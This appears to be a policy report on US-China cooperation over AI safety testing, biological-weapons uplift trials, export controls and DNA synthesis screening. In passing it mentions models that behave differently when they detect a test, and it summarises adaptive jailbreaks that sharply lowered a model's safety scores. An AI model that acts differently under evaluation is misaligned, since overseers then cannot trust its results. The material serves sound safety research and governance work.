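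The larger problem is the study's age. Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024 and finished their analysis that June. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, and many of those from Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. China, by contrast, first issued its national framework three months after the analysis ended, and the framework now covers loss of control and CBRN weapons. The two countries probably agree less about bias today than the study found, but probably more about dangerous capabilities, since Trump's officials also test for hacking and biological risks. Siddiqui and colleagues expected American interest in technical standards and in limited talks with Beijing to survive the change of president, and it has.

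### What 13 experts thought was feasible

Kimmel took some of the topics for his 2026 survey from that study. Seven former officials and six track 2 or AI safety experts rated each topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that government talks would make meaningful progress) and again for value (how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks).

When Kimmel combined the two ratings, four topics scored highest: CBRN and explosive threats from current or near-future models, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk. He thinks the first three scored well because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests mostly coincide. He recommends a working group that starts with easy exchanges of information, such as incidents each government has seen and what it learned from them, and takes on more ambitious work later.

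Thirteen people are too few to establish a reliable ranking. If one of the seven former officials had given a topic 5 instead of 2, the group's average would have risen by 0.43, enough to change the order of topics with similar scores. The track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every topic, but the same six people gave all those ratings, so two or three very optimistic participants could have raised every average. The panel of former officials also included nobody from the Chinese side.

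The survey is more useful for its warnings. Former negotiators know how talks fail, so their doubts about 10 of the 12 topics deserve attention even without a precise number.

The two countries have most reason to cooperate on weapons threats, but the content of tests for these threats is the most dangerous to share. The delegations could discuss how they organise the tests without revealing the questions.

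### American proposals

Several American experts have proposed versions of that approach. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) argue that the two countries should share how they look for risks but not what they find. Testers could discuss how to set up a red team, how to use other AI models in red-teaming, and how to keep laboratory studies safe. They would not share the tricks that make a model misbehave or any dangerous biological or chemical knowledge.

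Knight and Singer make a similar distinction for safeguards. They would discuss tools outside the model, such as content filters and limits on use, because these don't reveal how the developer built the model, but they wouldn't discuss methods that require access to its inner workings. This distinction makes sense for protecting a developer's designs, but it may not do enough to protect the safeguards themselves. Guest and Williams warn that detailed knowledge of some defences makes them easier to get around. A developer could safely tell a rival that it filters replies as well as requests, but shouldn't reveal which words or patterns trigger the filter.

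They also use gene editing to argue that outside pressure can improve Chinese rules. After the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins, China punished him, tightened its law and set up a national ethics committee. The case is encouraging, but his work had caused a scandal that embarrassed Beijing, and few people were making money from editing embryos. Restrictions on AI models, by contrast, would affect some of China's most important companies.

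In the approach Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "AI safety in parallel", each country makes its own models safer for its own reasons, whatever the other does, and the two exchange knowledge that helps them do so. His *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) gives a rough test of what to share. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. If technical details seemed too risky to share, the two sides could discuss their general approaches to testing.

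The numbers are only an illustration, since nobody can measure safety and capability on a common scale. Small gains can also add up. Ten techniques that each made a model 2% more capable would together make it about 22% more capable, if the gains compounded. Officials would therefore have to keep track of everything they had shared, as well as judging each item.

Sheehan doesn't expect the exchanges to create trust, since the Americans can't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk seriously. But in a long conversation, experts can usually tell whether the other side has thought hard about a problem and worked on it, which would help each government predict what the other might do. He also wants Americans to learn from China's experience of registering and testing models under compulsory rules. RAND makes the same point about incident reporting, which all three of China's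 AI regulations required in some form by early 2025.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander adopt Sheehan's idea and set tighter limits on the agenda. They propose that the two countries regularly exchange testing protocols, red-teaming methods and ways to reduce risk for a short list of dangers, such as hacking, weapons and failures in critical infrastructure. The talks would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China to give up open-weight releases. The two sides could still work on making open-weight models more secure, a technical problem neither has solved.

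The two sides would not trade concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander contrast this with the view of Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, who wants agreements that would place some limits on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American AI. In May they quoted their Brookings colleague Kyle Chan, who hoped for official channels, non-binding safety guidelines and limited sharing of information about incidents. They thought it too early for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines, which the analyst Paul Triolo had suggested (MacCarthy and Schonander's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026)). This was somewhat too pessimistic, since two months later the governments agreed on an incident channel, though without red lines.

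Sheehan also insists that Washington should walk away from the talks if Beijing only wants to trade safety cooperation for access to chips. Walking away will be harder now that trade negotiators lead the dialogue.

### Chinese proposals

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua comes close to the American position. According to AI Safety in China, in May 2026 she called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic". She recommended narrow exchanges where interests overlap and both countries clearly face the risk, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation. She also objected to the idea of an AI race, which she thinks weakens incentives for safety and increases mistrust.

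Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants any exchange of evaluation and red-teaming methods to be reciprocal, and says China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She would limit the talks to high-risk subjects, so that security doesn't become an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or the movement of scientists. She also wants developing countries to take part in global AI governance.

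Cai's demand for reciprocity is reasonable, but the two sides may have trouble agreeing on what counts as an equal exchange. American testers have more experience testing for dangerous capabilities, so if each side described its best test of a model's hacking ability, China would probably learn more. China could offer its experience with compulsory testing and incident reports, and its testers' knowledge of how safeguards fail when models are used in Chinese. An American official might not consider this a fair return for technical methods.

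A narrower rule would avoid the need to compare values. At one meeting, the two teams could exchange the same kind of document about the same kind of test, such as a description of how each team checks an automated grader. That would satisfy Cai without the bargaining that both Sheehan and MacCarthy and Schonander reject. It would also help with Cai's objection to American frameworks, because neither document would be the standard for judging the other.

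### Weapon locks and joint verification

Supporters of sharing often cite the Cold War. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without authority from detonating a nuclear weapon. The Americans benefited because a rogue Soviet officer with a working bomb would have endangered them too. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

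In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet and American scientists also worked together to measure an underground nuclear explosion at each country's test site, which helped the two governments make progress on limiting such tests. Under the later Open Skies Treaty, members could photograph each other's territory from unarmed aircraft, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. The country being photographed could inspect the plane before it took off.

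These cases show that rivals can share safety technology and can limit what an inspector sees to what both sides have agreed. MacCarthy and Schonander conclude that the United States and China should be able to exchange methods for red-teaming models for weapons risks, but they concede that the comparison is imperfect.

The comparison between AI safeguards and locks on bombs is weakest on the technology itself. A lock makes a bomb harder to misuse without making it more powerful, whereas many AI safety techniques also improve the model. An engineer can explain a lock without explaining the weapon, but developers train a model's refusals into the same parameters that hold its abilities. A lock also works because the government keeps the bomb, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

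AI models are also harder to measure than nuclear explosions, because a model's score depends on how testers question it and some models behave differently when they detect a test. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union also had treaty limits to check. Washington and Beijing have not agreed on any limits for AI models, so they could not use a joint measurement to check compliance.

Another difference is that companies own the best AI models and much of the knowledge about testing them, and they also have competitors at home. The American government controlled its nuclear weapons and could decide to share a lock, but a government that wants to share a company's red-teaming method would first have to get it from the company.

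American officials decided against giving Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons, partly because they feared that Pakistan would keep the weapons at higher readiness if it felt more secure. RAND sees the same risk in making a rival's AI more reliable. It also finds that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated because their experts already knew each other, while a lack of earlier contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan. This supports holding modest talks now, despite objections in Washington to any talks. Experts who have spent years comparing harmless procedures will be better prepared if an emergency requires them to share something sensitive.

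### Export rules in both countries

A tester who decides something is safe to share may still need legal permission. American researchers who work with foreign colleagues typically have to check them against sanctions lists and consult the Commerce Control List, which sets out the goods, software and technology that need export checks. Bucknall and colleagues note that few of these tools deal with the risks of a specific technology. A researcher could follow the procedure correctly and still get little guidance on whether a red-teaming method is sensitive.

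Information that is already public usually falls outside American export rules. Siddiqui and colleagues also note that the Biden administration created exemptions so that American companies could work with Chinese ones on technical standards. Protocols are therefore easier to share than evaluations. A company could discuss a published testing standard fairly easily, but unpublished software for testing a model's hacking skills would need much closer legal review.

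Access to models is the most uncertain area. After the US government barred foreign access to Fable and Mythos in June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public altogether. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. A Chinese institute planning to test either model could have lost its access within a day. Anthropic had also refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

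China's commerce and science ministries also published draft export controls on 16 October 2026, which would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict another 26. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, from advanced large models to agents (Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026)). The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on important sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, critical information systems or central government work (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)). The restricted category matters more to testers, because Chinese officials were unlikely to offer the banned technologies for a joint test anyway.

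Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the proposed revision to China's export controls as routine and not aimed at any country. Others saw it as part of China's rivalry with the United States. The ministries invited public comment until 15 November and planned to announce a final version afterwards. A consultant quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) said the requirement to register exports of the listed technologies would take effect immediately, even for exports already under way. The consultant added that in most cases control does not mean a ban.

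The draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). An American tester could therefore keep sending questions to a model on a Chinese server, but a Chinese company might need a licence to install an unreleased model at an American institute for closer study. Technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt.

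US and Chinese teams could avoid most legal problems in both countries by publishing a method before they discuss it. This would work for a red-teaming procedure or a way of checking translations, but not for a hacking test, because publishing the test would give it to criminals as well as to the other government.

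## Testing models for help with biological weapons

Publishing a method before discussing it would solve most of the legal problems, but testers can't publish everything they use to examine a model's knowledge of biology. Yet both countries want to prevent the danger from biological weapons. The experts in Kimmel's survey ranked weapons threats among the most promising topics for official talks. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from combining AI and biology. When Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* urged them to start work on the problem.

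### Questions, red teams and trials

The cheapest way to judge a model is to ask it difficult questions and compare its answers with those of human specialists. Several American developers use the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. According to *AI and biological risk*, models outperform 94% of expert virologists on this test, even in the experts' own specialities. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models are also better than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting in biology and chemistry.

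These scores measure what a model knows, but not what a person could do with its answers. SecureBio, an American non-profit that works on the virology test, calls the connection between scores and real-world risk an open question in its *2025 in Review*. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far biosecurity tests as a whole are from estimating that risk.

In expert red-teaming, biologists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how useful it would be to an attacker. They can follow up on interesting replies, and they may notice when several innocent-looking answers are dangerous in combination. But they can also spot the model's mistakes and ask better questions, which beginners often can't, so a red team of virologists may overestimate how much the model would help an amateur.

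An uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps people with a task. Testers randomly divide people into two groups, give only one group access to a model, and set both groups the same tasks. Such trials are slow and expensive. Most public studies have asked people only to find information or write plans, and the few earlier trials in a real laboratory were very small or short.

### Calculating uplift

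Uplift is how much better people do with a model than without it. The comparison group normally has internet access, because an attacker would have it too.

Suppose 200 beginners attempt a harmless laboratory exercise. Of the 100 who have only the internet, 20 succeed. Of the 100 who also have a model, 30 succeed. The uplift is 10 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5.

Some of that difference could be luck. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary if the testers repeated the trial, is √(0.2 × 0.8/100 + 0.3 × 0.7/100), or about 6 points. The usual 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, so the true effect could range from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 22. The testers can't conclude either that the model helped or that it was useless. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be 4 to 16 points,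 which would be good evidence of uplift.

### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without a teacher on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

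Both groups could use the internet, but one had all AI tools blocked. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The people who marked the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

| Measure | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
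| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% |

On the main measure, the group with models did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

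The interval is so wide because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

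Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis that combined all the tasks, they estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, which they had registered in advance.

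The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, was one of the trial's two funders. Its members would benefit from a finding that their models are harmless. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board, but neither controlled the design. The trial was also registered in advance and marked blind, so it is hard to see how they could have influenced the main result.

A trial done entirely on computers had a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The beginners with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The two results are compatible, because a model can supply a correct written answer more easily than it can teach someone to work with their hands.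 In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on this practical skill, often called tacit knowledge, as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian extremist who managed the complex chemistry needed to make a bomb. His case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes overcome such a barrier, but it doesn't show how often, and chemistry may be a poor guide to work with living cells.

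### What the trial says about later models

The participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available partway through. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Models often gave wrong technical details for one of the core tasks, and a newer model that made fewer of these mistakes could raise the success rate considerably.

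AI agents can now also do some of the work. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes how agents may increasingly coordinate specialised biological software for tasks from planning experiments to running automated laboratories. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-5 has designed and carried out experiments through a commercial laboratory. A person's lack of practical skill matters less if a machine does the laboratory work.

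The participants may not have got the most out of their models either. They had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. But those who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

In other ways the trial was easier than a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. The trial also didn't include trained biologists, who might gain more from a model because they would recognise its errors. It is good evidence that beginners could do less with the models of mid-2025 than written tests suggested, but it can't show that the models of late 2026 are safe.

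### How American developers set their thresholds

Most leading developers' safety policies name dangerous abilities and compare them with test results, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers are converging on a threshold for biology called "non-expert uplift". A model crosses it when it gives people without specialist training the knowledge and troubleshooting help they would otherwise need from an expert.

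Anthropic's lower threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain known types of weapon and use them. Its higher threshold concerns new types of chemical or biological weapon. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, describe how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections that go with the lower threshold. Anthropic called this decision "precautionary and provisional", so it isn't proof that the model had reached the threshold.

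Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 also treats that model as reaching the lower threshold. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

Other American companies define their limits differently. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) found that Meta was the only company with thresholds based on outcomes, meaning the harm a model could lead to, but called them too high. xAI had numerical thresholds but didn't specify what it would do if a model exceeded one.

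*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that "meaningful uplift", the usual wording in company policies, lacks the numbers that consistent enforcement would require. If a trial found that a model made success 1.4 times as likely, one company could call that meaningful and another could dismiss it without either breaking its own policy.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes common minimum thresholds based on expected harm, which is the chance of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people by one in a million, the expected harm would be 0.1 deaths a year. If the true increase were one in 10,000, it would be 10 deaths a year. Testers could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, because there have been too few biological attacks to estimate the chance reliably. A common threshold would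 still require companies to state their assumptions, which officials in another country could then question.

### What Chinese evaluators have found

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested how well models found errors in biological laboratory work, what they knew about biological hazards and what they knew about chemical ones. The two tests of hazardous knowledge also checked whether models refused inappropriate requests. None of the tests compared what people could do with and without a model. The researchers said that most models might be in the yellow zone, and that they would need a more detailed study of how an attack might happen before they could say more.

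Shanghai AI Lab's February update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers five dangers but leaves out biology and chemistry. The lab's best-known biological results therefore date from mid-2025, as does the Hong trial.

Concordia AI has published more recent results from its monitoring platform, which tracks models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers and includes an index of biological risk. According to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, which covers the third quarter of 2025, that index had risen by 38% in a year. In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform less than a month earlier, so changes in the tests may explain part of the increase.

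The most detailed Chinese assessment of a single model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). It covers an August version of the model that CAISI had tested in the spring. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work, but Concordia AI agreed the fee in advance and DeepSeek could not change the findings. The model did better than humans on some biological tests and might make certain sensitive laboratory tasks easier to understand. Overall, its dangerous abilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models.

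Concordia AI also attacked the model's safeguards with jailbreaks that adapted to its replies. The model's safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points on a 100-point scale. Additional guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. Downloaded copies may run without those guardrails, so an open-weight release could lose a lot of protection in biology.

The comparison in that assessment included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so Chinese testers can examine at least some American models for biological risk.

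Testing models for help with biological weapons is still unusual in China, where tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws and values, according to a CAICT report summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

### How the thresholds compare

Anthropic's lower threshold resembles a Chinese yellow line more than a red one. A model that reaches Anthropic's lower threshold or a yellow line needs stronger safeguards, but its developer doesn't have to stop. In mid-2025, Anthropic and the Shanghai researchers were similarly unsure whether models had reached these levels.

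The thresholds differ mainly in how they deal with open weights. Concordia AI and Z.ai addressed this in November 2026 with a framework that applies the red and yellow lines to open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers should set stricter triggers for these models because they lose control of them at release. A level of biological ability that is acceptable behind a company's filters might therefore be too high for a model that anyone can download.

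The framework is voluntary, and Z.ai still has to show that it will follow it, because GLM-5.2 readily answered sensitive biological questions in CAISI's tests. It would be a good sign if Z.ai applied the stricter trigger and withheld a model's weights because of a biological result.

The two sides may also worry about different attackers. American thresholds focus on beginners. Tse and colleagues think the largest open-weight models are mainly at risk of misuse by well-resourced groups, because running and retraining them takes expensive hardware and expertise. But they add that one group could remove the safeguards and share the altered model with many others. A beginner might then need only an account with someone who runs it. A delegation that planned tests for misuse by only one kind of attacker would miss part of the danger.

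### Why these tests are hard to share

An attacker can learn from a set of questions about biological weapons even without the answers, because the questions show which problems experts consider difficult and important. A marking guide is worse, because it explains what a correct answer contains. Even a list of the questions a particular model answers well would show an attacker what to use that model for.

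Biological tests, like hacking tests, could help a rival government build a more dangerous model. The methods for getting a model's best performance are especially sensitive, but a foreign tester would need them to reproduce a score.

Some American testing for weapons risks is classified, so an American delegate may be unable to say even whether a particular biological test exists. Chinese officials probably work under similar restrictions. If both delegations avoid the subject, neither can tell whether the other has run no tests or is not allowed to discuss them.

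A badly prepared exchange of tests could make this worse by increasing each government's fear of the other's biological research. A rival might take a very detailed set of questions about weapons as a sign that its owner was studying how to make them. NTI's article on the Washington summit warns in its headline that perception, rather than capability, may drive the risk of AI-enabled biological weapons.

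### What the two sides could exchange

Trial design is the most useful thing to share. Testers can explain how they choose participants, what the comparison group may use, how they keep markers from knowing who had access to a model, and how many people they need, without mentioning a dangerous task. Hong and colleagues have already published much of this. Before a meeting, Chinese researchers could also read NIST's draft guide to measuring uplift and prepare criticisms.

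The two countries could also share the cost of a trial. Recruiting 640 participants would be a large project for one laboratory, but American and Chinese teams could each recruit 320 and follow the same plan. They would analyse each country's results separately before combining them, because differences in language, education and laboratory practice could affect participants' success. The separate results could also show whether models helped in only one of the countries, which neither team could find out alone.

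For a first joint trial, the tasks should be harmless and as far as possible from weapons work. Beginners could, for example, learn to keep a yeast culture healthy or work out why a school experiment had failed. Such tasks still require people to follow instructions, notice mistakes and use their hands. But success with yeast may not predict success with anything dangerous. To check, each government could privately compare results from the harmless tasks with those of its own secret tests, and tell the other only whether the two sets of results generally agreed.

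Grading standards are also fairly safe to discuss. The two teams could agree on when a partly correct answer counts, how many experts should mark it and what happens when they disagree. They could practise on answers about an ordinary subject such as brewing. Hong and colleagues found that counting completed steps revealed effects that a pass-or-fail grade missed, a lesson that applies to any long task. But for a dangerous task, each team should keep its step-by-step results to itself.

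A common reporting format would make published results easier to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers' methods, comparison groups and formats all differ, which makes it hard for European officials to judge their assessments. A short form for American and Chinese testers could ask for:

- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were on;
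- the kind of test, and whether its questions are secret;
- the number of participants or experts, and their training;
- what the comparison group could use;
- the success rates, with the uncertainty around the difference;
- the threshold, and what the developer did after the result.

The European rules could give both sides a neutral starting point, because they apply to powerful models offered in Europe wherever the developer is based. Concordia AI has already taken part in the European AI Office's discussions about the qualifications outside evaluators should have.

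Testers could also compare how they decide what to publish. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security reviewed the risks of publishing the Hong trial and approved publication. If American and Chinese institutes shared their review procedures, each would better understand why the other's reports omit some information.

Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure systems that let people run a secret test without seeing its data. A Chinese institute could one day use such a system to run an American test on a Chinese model and receive only a score. Both sides would first have to trust the system, and they could try it out with the questions about brewing.

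## Controlling access to powerful biotechnology

To act on a model's biology advice, a person needs genetic material, equipment and often the help of a commercial laboratory, so several suppliers have a chance to check who the customer is. Managed access limits a tool, dataset or material to vetted users, with more checks where the danger is greater. AI developers and DNA makers both have to decide which strangers to serve, so AI talks and biosecurity talks could usefully cover managed access together.

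So far, US-China dialogues have mostly covered AI and biosecurity in separate meetings. Concordia AI found few biosecurity specialists in the track 2 dialogues on AI, and trade negotiators lead the official talks. The United States could combine the subjects fairly easily, because NIST writes the American standards for screening DNA orders and houses CAISI, which tests models for biological risks. China divides the work among more agencies. Asia Centre for Health Security's *Emerging Biosecurity Landscape in China* (2026) lists seven lead institutions for biosecurity, including the ministries for science, agriculture, public security and state security, but not the internet regulator, which clears AI services.

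The word "biosecurity" could also cause misunderstanding because its definitions differ. The World Health Organization uses it to mean protecting dangerous biological materials from theft, loss or misuse. China's 2020 Biosecurity Law uses it to mean a national condition in which the country can withstand biological threats and biotechnology develops steadily. The law also covers epidemics and invasive species, so a Chinese delegation invited to discuss biosecurity might reasonably include an expert on crop pests.

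### Five points of control

*Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), groups preventive measures into four categories: general AI models, biological data, biological AI tools, and DNA synthesis together with laboratories. Laboratory equipment and services are worth treating separately from DNA synthesis because different companies control them.

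The developer of a closed general model decides who may use it and for what. Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards to block sensitive questions about biology and hacking, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. The company had earlier shared Mythos with partners in Project Glasswing, a scheme for strengthening software, which grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries but included no Chinese organisations. Neither the American order of June 2026 nor China's voluntary guidance requires developers to vet people who ask about biology, and developers of open-weight models can't vet their users.

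Specialised biological models learn from DNA or protein data instead of mainly from text. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's shape, and researchers have used the Evo models to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Universities and companies build these models and often publish them in full, giving up control of them. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent calls for developers to check who uses the most capable models, much as banks check their customers. Such checks are still mostly a proposal in both the US and China. A sensible rule would distinguish models that predict shapes, which mainly help people understand existing biology, from models that generate new sequences, which may produce dangerous ones that DNA makers don't recognise.

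Databases, universities and research funders control biological data, but both governments already restrict human genetic data. A US Justice Department rule from 2025 limits bulk transfers of Americans' genetic data to China, and China revised its own rules on 11 November 2026. Foreign organisations may not collect or store China's human genetic resources inside the country, according to Xinhua's *China issues revised rules on management of human genetic resources* (2026). To use these resources for research, they must work with a Chinese institution. The National Health Commission must approve every international project and every export of samples. The US and Chinese rules protect privacy and what each government regards as a national resource, but they do little about data on dangerous pathogens, which could help someone train a harmful biological model.

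Manufacturers of laboratory equipment can refuse a sale, and some can build controls into their machines. The main example is the benchtop synthesiser, which lets a laboratory make its own DNA instead of ordering it. A new American policy requires these machines to run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised, but it applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many older ones already in use, 王 reported in a Chinese science newspaper (*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 2026). The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back but doesn't oblige them to. China's Biosecurity Law provides for a list of important equipment and special biological materials whose buyers must register, and private individuals may not buy anything on the list. The protection this offers depends on what officials include. Neither country's approach clearly covers commercial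 laboratories that run experiments for distant clients, which may now include AI agents.

### How a DNA maker screens an order

A laboratory that needs a gene usually sends its sequence to a company that makes the DNA and ships it back. IFP, an American think tank, points out that the company learns from the order both what the customer wants and who the customer is. Synthesis screening uses both pieces of information.

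Software compares the sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", meaning DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks whether the customer's institution exists, whether the person works there and whether the delivery address makes sense. If either check finds a possible problem, an expert examines the order and may ask the customer to explain the research. The supplier then ships the DNA or refuses the order, and keeps a record. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* emphasizes recordkeeping because investigators could use the records to trace a threat that screening had missed.

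Expert review of flagged orders can be expensive. Suppose a supplier receives 10,000 orders a month, one of which is dangerous, and its software wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The experts must clear about 200 false alarms to find one real problem, which takes 100 hours at half an hour each. A supplier with thin profits will be tempted to approve any flagged order from a well-known university. Zhang (2025), in *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology*, described this problem among Chinese DNA makers, which had very low profit margins, lacked enough expert judgment, and habitually decided by the customer's identity.

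The United States tightened its rules on buying synthetic DNA on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and red-team both the screening software and the suppliers. Until now, suppliers have vouched for their own compliance. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

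*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) notes that China has no national guidance on such screening. Zhang's centre at Tianjin University surveyed the country's DNA makers in a study that ended in March 2025. Its findings compare with the American policy as follows.

| | American policy, for federally funded buyers | What the Tianjin survey found in China |
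|---|---|---|
| Shortest order screened | 50 nucleotides (DNA letters) | 50 at some companies, 200 at others |
| Software | Verified by NIST | Several kinds, with local databases updated monthly or even yearly |
| Reporting | Flagged orders go to federal authorities | Some companies have a system, others don't |
| Records | At least eight years | Varies between companies |
| Foreign and domestic orders | Same standard | Stricter for foreign orders |

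The comparison is too favorable to the United States because it measures American rules that are not yet fully in force against Chinese practice. The policy also leaves out private laboratories, companies and individuals, so an American supplier that serves only them may do no better than a Chinese one. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told reporters that he hoped suppliers would screen everyone anyway but considered the 50-nucleotide minimum a weakness. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted, according to 王, that NIST would get the money for all its new work. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to every supplier, and NTI wants Congress to merge them and pass the result early in 2027.

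### Why one lax supplier weakens the others

A dangerous customer needs only one supplier willing to fill the order. According to Zakaria and colleagues, 69 of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Others probably screen without advertising it.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. Suppose exactly 80% do, and each catches 90% of dangerous orders. A customer who placed a dangerous order with a randomly chosen supplier would have a 72% chance of being caught and perhaps reported. But a customer who knew which suppliers didn't screen could order from one of them.

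For this reason, Monrad and colleagues also want policies and disclosures to leave some doubt about which suppliers are lax. The American policy makes that harder because researchers have to know which suppliers are certified, and anyone who sees the list can work out which suppliers are missing. The problem would shrink if Congress required all suppliers to screen, but lax suppliers abroad would remain.

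Suppliers that don't screen also win customers from those that do, because they can charge less and deliver faster. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that requiring all suppliers to screen would remove this disadvantage and probably make screening more cost-effective through economies of scale.

Even companies that have promised to screen orders can fail. In one red-team exercise, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus genome to an invented organisation with no laboratory. The 36 included 12 of the 13 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in the exercise.

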